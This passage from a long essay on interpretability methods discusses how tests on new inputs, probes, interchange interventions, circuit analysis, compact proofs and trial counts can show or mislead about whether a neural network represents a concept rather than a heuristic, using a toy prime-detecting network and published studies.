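| Judging prices, different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, different language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, added distraction | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 97%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

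Counterfactual simulation was best for eight of the ten changes. The probe's results for prices show the risk of relying on familiar data. The probe scored 0.96 on prices in the usual format, better than counterfactual simulation, but only 0.63 after the change.

The method needs an existing causal model, which is why its advantage was small for the exam questions. They cover many subjects and share little besides their format. The method also requires running the network on the new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't be used to predict which inputs will cause trouble. Where it works, it helps explain the failure. A model that judges prices in a familiar format has the relevant variables, and when it fails on another format, it has often not computed them properly there, rather than never having had them.

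Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used only familiar inputs to predict how models would behave on new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, because every training string passed both or failed both. The first rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The second also requires each closing bracket to come after its matching opening bracket. The new strings, such as "())(", passed only the first rule.

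All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On new strings, most followed one of the two rules fairly consistently, but a few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, where it would have been right only about 75% of the time. The researchers suggest that the shortcut remained from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, a network can contain a good rule for familiar inputs and still use a worse one on new inputs.

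The researchers tried to predict which rule a network would follow by looking at its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier symbols affect the answer. In some networks, a head picked out either the positions where too many brackets had closed or the positions where they had not. Networks with such a head on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new ones. The result was similar for 79 networks that turned statements, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", into questions. Networks with a head that focused on the main verb's "does" were more likely to move the right word to the front in sentences where moving the first one would be wrong.

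Yet the heads did not always help the network apply the rule they predicted. When the researchers made all heads in a bracket network attend equally to every symbol, networks with one type of head became worse at the nesting rule, as expected, but networks with the other, more common type became better. A head can therefore track nesting and still interfere with applying the rule. The same change reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so a test on familiar inputs would have missed most of its effect.

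Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a pattern can be useful for prediction without being part of the mechanism. This conclusion is reasonable, but it makes their evidence less useful for deciding what a network represents. Their method also needs many networks trained on the same task and a short list of rules those networks might have learned. Nobody has these for a large language model.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition that attempts something similar with much larger models. Entrants get an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes, for example when a triangle has different side lengths. Guessing gives 50%. In the organisers' first trials, a method based on the model's confidence reached 69.2% (±10.1 points), and a probe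 on its activations reached 58.4% (±7.5 points), which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

### What a failure can show

Those who think an imperfect network can represent its target need to know where a failure occurs, as with GPT-J's wrong sums. If a model gets a price in lira wrong because its internal state puts the price in the wrong range, the state misrepresents the price. If the state is right but a later step doesn't use it, the failure isn't evidence that the model lacks the concept.

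Failures on new inputs support the heuristic view when a specific heuristic predicts which inputs the network will get wrong. The density rule, for example, predicts an error when a thin shape is on top of the stack. The orbit transformer's failures give much weaker support, since they show that it lacks Newton's law in a usable form but not what it has instead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a translation system that seems to respond either to gender or to professions associated with a gender. Both interpretations can hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so researchers can decide between them only by testing their different predictions on new inputs.

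If representation is a matter of degree and purpose, failure on new inputs narrows the claim that a network represents a concept. The narrower claim is useful only if its limit comes from the network itself. "Represents prices in familiar formats" meets this condition if the network does not compute the relevant variables in other formats. "Represents primes up to 48" and "finds the bottom shape except when a thin one lies on top" do not meet it.

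Success on new inputs is ambiguous too, because a broader heuristic can also produce it. A network that checks for divisibility by every prime up to 31 would pass any test on the numbers from 101 to 1,000, even if its training stopped at 100, and would first fail at 1,369. In the bracket experiment, every new string broke the nesting rule, so a network that rejected them all got a perfect score for following the rule. A network that rejected anything unlike the strings it had learned to accept would have got the same score. Adding strings with unusually deep nesting, which the rule accepts, would help to distinguish this network from one that follows the rule.

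## Why probes and interventions can mislead

Like tests on new inputs, probes and interventions, which examine a network's internals, can suggest that a network represents a concept when it doesn't, or miss a concept that it does represent.

### What a successful probe has found

Let a₂, a₃ and a₅ be 1 when the prime network's neurons for 2, 3 and 5 are active and 0 otherwise. A linear probe for primality then needs only this formula, and answers "prime" when the score is positive:

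score = 0.5 − a₂ − a₃ − a₅

The score is positive only when all three neurons are inactive, so the probe's 93% accuracy comes entirely from detecting numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. No probe on these neurons could do better, because all three are inactive for both 47 and 49.

A large probe can also memorise which of the first 100 numbers are prime, so it can succeed even if the layer it reads only copies the input digits. A linear probe can do the same if the layer has enough neurons. With several hundred neurons and random weights, some linear probe would almost certainly fit any set of labels for 100 numbers.

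In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. To check a probe for primes, we could pick 25 of the first 100 numbers at random, call them "red", and train the same kind of probe to recognise them. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

| Probe | Accuracy for "prime" | Accuracy for "red" |
|---|---|---|
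| Linear, on the three inner neurons | 93% | About 75% |
| Large and non-linear, on the digits | 100% | 100% |

The large probe's perfect score for "prime" is no evidence about the network, since the probe does equally well on meaningless labels. The small probe can do little better on the control task than answer "not red" every time, so its 93% score for "prime" must come from something in the activations that is related to primality. But "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5" is also related to primality, so the control task doesn't show whether the network represents the target or the heuristic.

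Another control replaces the first part of the network with a random function. If a probe can then no longer learn the property, Li and colleagues say, the trained part was probably helping to compute it. The comparison with an untrained Othello network was a control of this kind.

This check matters because inputs can contain more information than they seem to. Suppose a network sees only the angle of a swinging pendulum at successive moments, and a probe finds the pendulum's speed in its activations. The network may have just stored the last few angles, which already determine the speed. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens that generalizes this. If n numbers describe the state of a system, under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are enough to reconstruct the state, though possibly in distorted form. Two numbers describe a pendulum's state, its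 angle and its speed, so five successive angles are enough.

Probes can also miss information that a network represents. In Othello-GPT, linear probes recovered the board poorly when researchers labeled the discs "black" and "white", but almost perfectly when they labeled them "mine" and "yours". A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher probed for the wrong property, or for the right one in the wrong format.

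### What an interchange intervention tests

Probes cannot show whether the network uses what they find, which is the main reason for intervening. Geiger and colleagues explain the logic with a circuit for the task that the child faced, judging whether two pairs stand in the same relation. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0.
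- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0.
- C, the output, is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0.

With the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. With the inputs 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs match, so B₂ = 1. If we run the circuit on the first set of inputs but set B₂ to its value from the second, C becomes 1.

A network implements this circuit if some part of it responds to such swaps in the same way. Geiger and colleagues give an example whose first hidden layer has four neurons:

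ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If x₃ = x₄, the last two neurons are both zero; otherwise, one of them is positive. Together they therefore correspond to B₂, which is 1 when their activations are equal. The first two neurons correspond to B₁ in the same way, and later neurons compare the pairs. Replacing the activations of the last two neurons with those from another input has the same effect on the answer as replacing B₂ in the circuit.

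Causal abstraction states this requirement in general terms. Let L be the network, H the simpler model, and i an intervention on the network. Let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the model, and let τ translate states of the network into states of the model. Then for every intervention that ω covers:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as intervening on the model directly.

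Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, then apply the inverse of φ to get back to activations. A method called distributed alignment search trains φ for this purpose, adjusting it until the network's answers after a swap match those of the model. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy:

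IIA = swaps after which the network gives the model's answer ÷ all swaps tested

Researchers calculate it on swaps they did not use for training. The procedure's weakness is that training rewards φ for any change to the activations that leads to the right answer, even if the network never makes that change by itself.

### Why every algorithm can fit

Philosophers met a version of this problem long before neural networks became common. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that simple accounts of what it takes to run a program were trivial, because a system could satisfy them too easily. David Chalmers replied that the program's parts must correspond to parts of the system with the right causal relations. Causal abstraction makes that reply precise, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it does not remove the problem.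 They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts or digital images can.
2. No two different inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible answer.
4. The algorithm's steps fit, in order, into the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

Geiger and colleagues noted that, under mild conditions, a network implements every algorithm for its task if nothing limits the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets one of these conditions, if we ignore rounding.

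For example, suppose a network uses the patched rule for primes, which gives the right answer for every number up to 120, and each layer also passes along the digits. A different algorithm counts a number's divisors and answers "prime" if there are exactly two. To test whether the network implements this second algorithm, we run it on 97, which has two divisors, and swap in the count from 91, which has four. If it does, the answer should become "not prime".

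An unrestricted φ can always achieve this. It extracts the digits of 91 from the activations, computes that 91 has four divisors, and makes that number one of its coordinates. After the swap, the inverse of φ maps the result to activations that make the network answer "not prime". The second assumption guarantees that φ can identify the input, and the third guarantees that suitable activations exist. The network therefore passes every test for counting divisors, even though only φ counts them.

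The theorem does not apply to the original three-neuron prime network. Its activations are the same for 47 and 49, and it gets some answers wrong.

### What happened when researchers trained the maps

The proof shows that such maps exist, but not that they can be found, so Sutter and colleagues looked for them. They trained a small network with three hidden layers on a version of the two-pairs task and compared three kinds of map. The simplest matched variables to individual neurons, the second was linear (in effect a rotation of the coordinates), and the third was a flexible non-linear network.

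With the linear map, an algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse, suggesting that the network makes the comparisons early. With the non-linear map, the same algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons happen. The most complex map achieved an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

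They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose a name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in practice the maps worked even when it didn't.

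The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item in the two-pairs task and works out the answer from there. Its IIA stayed near 50%, or chance, with all three kinds of map. In the main experiments, suitable maps were hard to learn only for this algorithm, although Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show that such maps are strikingly hard to learn. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small, because the first item does seem to be recoverable from the activations. If so, this is the opposite mistake, in which an intervention fails to find something that is there.

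### Restricting the map to linear functions

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. The Pythia experiments give this some support. Non-linear maps with eight layers fitted the model with 410 million weights almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before it had learned anything. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only by the end of training, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's. Another reason to prefer linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read information in a linear format.

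Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in other formats. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained by Csordás and colleagues to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. If the same symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along one line, and no rotation can separate them. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable stored in this kind of non-linear format in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who use only linear methods are unlikely to find one.

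Linear maps can also produce false successes, which is a more serious problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly continues "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". They add one neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a linear map can make it seem that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

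Suppose the added neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Suppose also that a separate direction is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones, and that the model continues with "are" when this value is positive. We can write the state for each sentence as a pair of numbers, with gender first:

- "The man next to the counter": (−1, −0.5)
- "The woman next to the counter": (1, −0.5)

The map now uses a coordinate halfway between the two directions, at 45 degrees to each. The two sentences differ along this coordinate only because of gender. But giving the first sentence the second one's value moves it by 1 in both directions, to (0, 0.5). The second component is now positive, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap has used a difference in gender to change grammatical number, although nothing in the model connects the two.

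Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can join any two directions in this way if one separates the inputs into two groups that are far enough apart relative to the spread within each, and the other steers the output. The two directions can be unrelated and at right angles to each other. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

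In Pythia-1B, researchers found a map that makes the subject's gender control the verb. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it could stretch and skew just two coordinates. This false result is harmless because nobody would propose that gender controls the verb, but a false result is more dangerous when the hypothesis is plausible.

### A carry that could add seven

Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, so it is reasonable to ask whether it represents the carry. Rotations had failed to locate the carry in an earlier benchmark, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues seemed to find it with their slightly more flexible map. Their interventions replaced the carry value in one sum with the value from another, and these worked well. For example, 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so giving the first sum the second's carry value should change its answer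 from 91 to 81.

They then tested whether the model used the map's two dimensions by removing them from the activations. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before the removal and an average of 99.12% when two random dimensions were removed instead. This is good evidence that the model does not depend on the map's dimensions, though not conclusive, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

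A carry changes the answer by 10. The researchers also trained new maps to make the same difference between inputs, carry or no carry, change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. Every one of these maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Correct addition never involves a carry that adds 7, so success with 10 was no evidence that the model carries.

For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In the same test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up, as expected if the model uses the distinction it makes.

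Llama may still represent the carry, perhaps in a non-linear format. The experiment shows that an intervention can succeed almost every time without being evidence that the model does or doesn't represent the carry.

Under Harding's condition, interventions should leave information about other properties unchanged. This would exclude the parasite in the "man" and "woman" example, because the swap is supposed to change only gender but also changes the direction for singular and plural. Enforcing the condition would require knowing in advance which other directions matter, and the map can combine any pair that is far enough apart.

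### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Testing a flexible map on held-out inputs can reveal overfitting, but the false successes above passed such tests. Sutter and colleagues calculated IIA on separate test data, and the parasites also worked on held-out sentences.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the topic, food or entertainment, control the answer, then tested it with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. On average, an intervention that changed the topic made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

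Testing on new examples of the same kind is therefore not enough to rule out a parasite. A parasite depends on a direction that separates two groups of inputs, and that direction will usually separate new members of those groups too. The changes of currency and language that Huang and colleagues used are a harder test, because they alter the inputs in ways that were absent from the map's training data.

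### Accepting that many algorithms fit

Geiger and colleagues instead respond to the theorem by accepting that a network implements any algorithm that some map can align with it, because the map gives researchers real control over the network. They deny only that every such algorithm explains what the network does.

They illustrate this with another circuit for the two-pairs task. Its variable D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂. D₂ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and A₃ = A₄ are both true or both false, and the circuit computes it from all four inputs in a single step. The output is a copy of D₂. This circuit has no variable for whether A₃ = A₄, but D₁ and D₂ together determine this, because A₃ = A₄ exactly when D₁ = D₂. We can therefore redescribe the circuit as if it had the variables B₁ and B₂, and by Geiger and colleagues' definition it implements the original algorithm.

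The redescription makes interventions awkward. In the original circuit, setting B₁ to 0 changes one variable. Here, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also rewire D₂ to compute whether A₃ and A₄ differ. Geiger and colleagues say that we might not want to attribute this circuit's success to representing whether the second pair match. If the faces in that pair became arrows, a system with a separate variable for "these two match" could feed the new comparison into it, but this circuit has no such variable.

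*Everything, everywhere, all at once* (Méloux et al., 2025) addresses the same kind of ambiguity. According to Sutter and colleagues, it showed that many algorithms can align with the same network. This need not be a problem, because one algorithm can be a summary of another. In the two-pairs experiment, one algorithm compared both pairs separately, another compared only the first, and the same network fitted both. The second algorithm summarizes the first, so someone can accept both. The two circuits of Geiger and colleagues do conflict, because only one contains something that represents the second comparison. Allowing only linear maps would exclude this particular redescription, since "D₁ equals D₂" is not a linear function of D₁ and D₂.

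This response is a sensible account of what "implements" should mean, but it weakens the case for treating a high IIA as evidence of representation. If an alignment establishes only control, a high IIA does not satisfy Harding's second criterion, that the system itself uses the information. A high IIA alone therefore can't support either the view that a network imperfectly represents its target or the view that it represents only a heuristic.

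### Circuits that serve every task

Another common method is to look for a circuit in a different sense, a small set of a network's parts responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by removing it and checking that performance falls. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also ask whether the same circuit recurs across examples of a task, and whether removing it harms that task more than others.

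They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half the examples. They did this once with large parts (whole attention heads and blocks of neurons) and once with individual neurons. The table gives results for two ways of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP.

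| | Large parts | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large parts were stable but barely specific to their tasks. Removing the addition circuit damaged addition, but on average, removing another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as removing its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of which were whole blocks of neurons. A researcher who studied only addition could mistake these general-purpose parts for a mechanism that adds.

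The choice of method also affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either circuit. For large parts, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task scored 0.23, while those that EAP-IG alone found for two different tasks scored 0.56.

Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani conclude that single neurons are too fine-grained to describe how a model performs a task in general. But a bag of heuristics would produce much the same pattern. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 matters for few additions, so it would seldom meet the threshold of being selected in half the examples. The method would then leave it out of the circuit for addition, even if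 the model depends on hundreds like it. Li and Subramani suggest that researchers might instead define a circuit as a fuzzy set of parts that varies with the input.

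## How to test for a concept against a rival heuristic

A test of one hypothesis means little if its rivals would pass too, as when a probe for "prime" succeeds on a network that checks only three divisors. Researchers can learn more from the same probes and interventions if they name a rival in advance and look for cases where the two hypotheses predict different results. Such a test has five steps:

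1. Write the target and the rival as explicit models, with a variable for every intermediate step.
2. List the disagreement inputs, on which the two models give different answers.
3. Compare how well each model predicts the network's answers to those inputs.
4. Intervene on the proposed vehicle and check which model predicts the result.
5. Repeat the comparison on new inputs and after further training.

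Sasaki and colleagues took a similar route with lengths, comparing rival formulas on close comparisons before they intervened.

### The test on the primes

For numbers up to 100, the target model needs four variables, one each for 2, 3, 5 and 7. Each variable is 1 if its prime divides n and n is not that prime, and 0 otherwise. The model outputs "prime" if n is greater than 1 and all four are 0. The rival has three variables, for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and outputs "prime" if all three are 0.

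The models give different answers only for 1, 2, 3, 5, 49, 77 and 91, so the network's answers to the other 93 numbers can't show which model fits better. An evaluator who draws 20 numbers at random, with repeats allowed, has a 23% chance of missing all seven.

Even these seven numbers are not an ideal test. A network can memorize the answers for 1, 2, 3 and 5, which leaves 49, 77 and 91. If those three were in the training data, the network may have memorized them too. If they were not, training gave it no reason to test for 7, because every other composite multiple of 7 up to 100 is also divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A fairer test is to train the network on all three and then try 119, 133 and 161, which are 7 times 17, 19 and 23. The evaluator should also include new primes such as 113 and 127, because a network that labels every unfamiliar number "not prime" would get 119, 133 and 161 right.

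Interventions can make the models give different answers on inputs where they normally agree. Both models reject 56, which is divisible by 2 and 7. If the researcher replaces the results of the tests for 2, 3 and 5 with those from 97, which none of these primes divides, the target model still rejects 56 because 7 divides it, but the rival now accepts it.

| Trial | Target model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
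| 49, no intervention | Not prime | Prime |
| 56, no intervention | Not prime | Not prime |
| 56, with the tests for 2, 3 and 5 taken from 97 | Not prime | Prime |
| 97, with the test for 7 taken from 49 | Not prime | No such test to swap |

The trial in the third row works for ten numbers: 14, 21, 28, 35, 42, 56, 63, 70, 84 and 98. However, a primality test that stops at the square root of n would never check whether 7 divides a number below 49, so it would accept the first five after the swap, just as the rival does. Only the last five separate the rival from both versions of the target, which is a good reason to write the models out in full.

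The researcher also has to decide in advance where in the network the concept is supposed to be represented, and which kinds of map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables to allow, because a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit.

Further training can show what a correction teaches the network. Suppose it rejects 119 but accepts 121 and 143, both multiples of 11. The researcher could train it to reject both, then try 187 and 209, which are also multiples of 11. If it rejects them and still accepts new primes, it has probably learned to test for divisibility by 11. If it accepts them, it has probably just memorized two answers.

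### When a hypothesis fits only some inputs

Real networks often match neither model completely. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis is mostly right or thoroughly misleading when 70% of interchange interventions succeed. One way to answer this is to find out which inputs the hypothesis fits.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes an early version of this approach. The researchers took 1,000 examples of a language task and linked two examples if swapping activations between them worked in both directions. They then looked for the largest group in which all the examples were linked to each other. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps an example out of the group.

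Their own method allows some failures and uses several hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they test swaps between all pairs of inputs, then collect as many inputs as they can while keeping the group's success rate above a set minimum. They assign the largest group to its hypothesis and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs. Any leftover inputs go to a trivial model, which always fits because it has no separate intermediate steps. The strength of the combination is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

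The method was tested on GPT-2 small with 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)", as well as on sums of three numbers. When every swap had to succeed, single hypotheses covered at most about half of the logical expressions, while one combination of hypotheses covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, single hypotheses covered all the expressions.

These gains in coverage do not by themselves show that the network switches between two ways of computing, because adding a hypothesis cannot reduce the number of inputs covered. The method also lists the inputs assigned to each hypothesis but gives no rule for assigning new inputs.

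Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add such a rule. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, find a part of the network that fits the hypothesis better than chance, and sort the inputs into groups in which at least 98% of pairs can swap activations successfully. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Swaps succeeded for only 24% of input pairs. The hypothesis held for questions about the first three statements or the last one, and usually failed for the six in between. When a classifier that used only position selected new inputs, 90% of swaps succeeded, and a classifier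 that used features of the model's activations raised this to 98%. The claim that the model finds answers by position near the ends of the list therefore predicts new cases, and its limited scope reflects how the model works.

A high success rate within a group is also uninformative if the group's members all share the property being tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li, Tan and colleagues tested a map that was supposed to isolate the language spoken in a city. Swaps succeeded only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of two cities that share a language should change nothing, so a map that had no effect would also pass.

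### Sorting the primes

For the prime network, keeping only correct answers removes at the start all seven inputs on which the heuristic and the concept disagree. If the hypothesis is that the output neuron represents "prime", every swap among the remaining 93 numbers succeeds, and the test does not detect the heuristic.

A hypothesis about the intermediate steps does better. Suppose the researcher compares the network with the full target model and swaps the activations of the three inner neurons. When the activations from 97 replace those from 14, the network answers "prime", while the target model still answers "not prime". The largest group of inputs in which all swaps succeed has 83 members and leaves out exactly the ten multiples of 7 that were useful before. The researcher can see from those ten numbers what the network is missing, so in this case sorting the inputs would lead to the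 rival even if nobody had thought of it.

Li, Tan and colleagues used sorting in this way on a version of GPT-2 small that judges whether "(A and B) or C" is true. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same answer, so the two algorithms have no disagreement inputs. The researchers started with only the final answer as a variable and found a place in the network where 78% of swaps worked. Sorting the inputs gave one group where "A and B" was always false, so the answer depended only on C, and another where "A and B" was always true. They therefore added "A and B" to the hypothesis and found a separate place where swapping it worked almost perfectly. They conclude that the model uses the first formula. The evidence is reasonable, but a direct comparison with the rival should also look for "A or C", which only the second formula computes.

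The paper acknowledges that its method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to start from, and that most of its tests used hypotheses with one variable. Large groups may be hard to find when several variables interact.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Another way to grade an explanation is to use it in a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input would prove such a bound, but it takes a long time. An explanation of how the network works allows a shorter proof. The proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. A good explanation therefore gives a short proof and a high guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using this to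 test how accurate and simple an explanation of a network's mechanism is, whatever method produced it.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks attend about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number that is one smaller, and copy whatever they attend to. The table shows three of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
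|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use the network's separate paths to check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The drop to 70.2% reflects what the explanation leaves out, not more mistakes by the networks. Among the shortest proofs, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers, as the explanation assumes.

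Suppose someone has proved that each inner neuron in the prime network detects its divisor. The three neurons have eight on-off combinations, so we can work out every answer the network will give by checking those eight. We can then calculate its accuracy on numbers up to 10,000, which is 85.6%, by counting rather than by running the network on each number. The hypothesis that the output neuron represents "prime" does not give us a similar shortcut.

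Proofs of this kind probably understate how accurate compressed solutions are. Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no known structure are a major obstacle. When they approximated four of a network's matrices separately, the worst possible combination of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The compressed prime network, whose errors come from interference, could therefore be closer to the target than the heuristic and still have a worse guarantee. The method is also unproven on large models, since the transformers they studied had a single layer and no ReLU neurons.

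### How many trials a claim needs

Experiments on larger networks have to rely on samples. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about how a network computes. They require a procedure that would assert the claim with probability at most α if it were false. If the claim is true and the procedure is certain to assert it eventually, then:

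average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D\*

The logarithm is natural. D\* is the information distance to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. It measures how much evidence each trial provides against that mechanism on average, if the researcher chooses the trials as well as possible. If D\* is zero, no amount of data is enough. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible trials and outcomes, and that every outcome is possible under every mechanism. As α gets smaller, the best procedures come close to this minimum, even if the researcher starts out knowing nothing about the mechanism.

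The calculation is simple when there is only one rival. Suppose interventions on disagreement inputs should succeed 90% of the time if the network computes the target, and 60% of the time if it follows the rival. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the target by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the target is right, ten trials will typically include nine successes and one failure, which multiplies the odds by about 9.6. For α = 0.05, the evidence has to reach 20 to 1. The distance is:

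D\* = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

Dividing log 20, which is about 3.0, by 0.226 gives a minimum of about 13 trials on average.

If the evaluator has to sample inputs at random and only 7% are disagreement inputs, the other 93% provide no evidence. The distance per trial falls to 7% of 0.226, and the minimum rises to about 190. A closer rival also raises the cost:

| Success rate under the rival | Disagreement inputs only | Random inputs, 7% of which disagree |
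|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13 | 190 |
| 75% | 41 | 590 |
| 85% | 275 | 3,900 |
| 87.5% | 990 | 14,000 |

For small gaps, the number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many trials. Without noise, the test would need far fewer. For example, the prime network always accepts 49, so a single answer rules out the target model.

The distance between two systems can be zero even when they work very differently. He, Wu and colleagues constructed a network of four noisy units that feed into each other and a simple chain in which signals travel only one way. If a researcher sets the input and reads the output two steps later, each output has the same probability in one system as in the other, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording one unit in the middle distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17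 trials.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He, Wu and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to output whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find where each network stored this information, the researchers ran it on two different beginnings of a sequence and copied the activations of some of its six hidden units from one run to the other. The network then read the same ending in both runs. The swap succeeded if the final answer was correct for the beginning that supplied the activations.

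A network's circuit here is the smallest set of units for which more than 90% of swaps succeed. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In one network, it shrank from four units to three between two stages of training, although accuracy stayed at 100%.

These differences concern how many units carry the information. Every network had a set of units that passed the test, so the differences do not show that some networks represent even and odd while others use a heuristic. Circuit size also depends on the 90% cutoff. A tiny change in a network can alter the size of its circuit by moving a set's success rate from 89.9% to 90.1%.

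The researchers then tested claims about seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were recalling capitals, answering multiple-choice questions, and working out which of two people receives something in sentences such as "John gave a drink to". A typical claim was that swapping at most three attention heads is enough to change the answer as intended more than 90% of the time. Before starting, they recorded each claim and how many trials they expected it to need.

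They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, and was typically about three times the theoretical minimum. The 5% limit on error applied to each claim separately, so a few of the 220 could have been false. But on a separate sample, every certified set of heads exceeded its threshold.

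The other three claims set the threshold at 98%, and the best sets in those tests succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time. Even at 98.1%, a test needs at least about 115,000 trials, so a budget of 200,000 was probably too small. When the researchers used the less careful but common method of measuring success on 100 prompts and comparing it with the threshold, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

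### What the tests leave open

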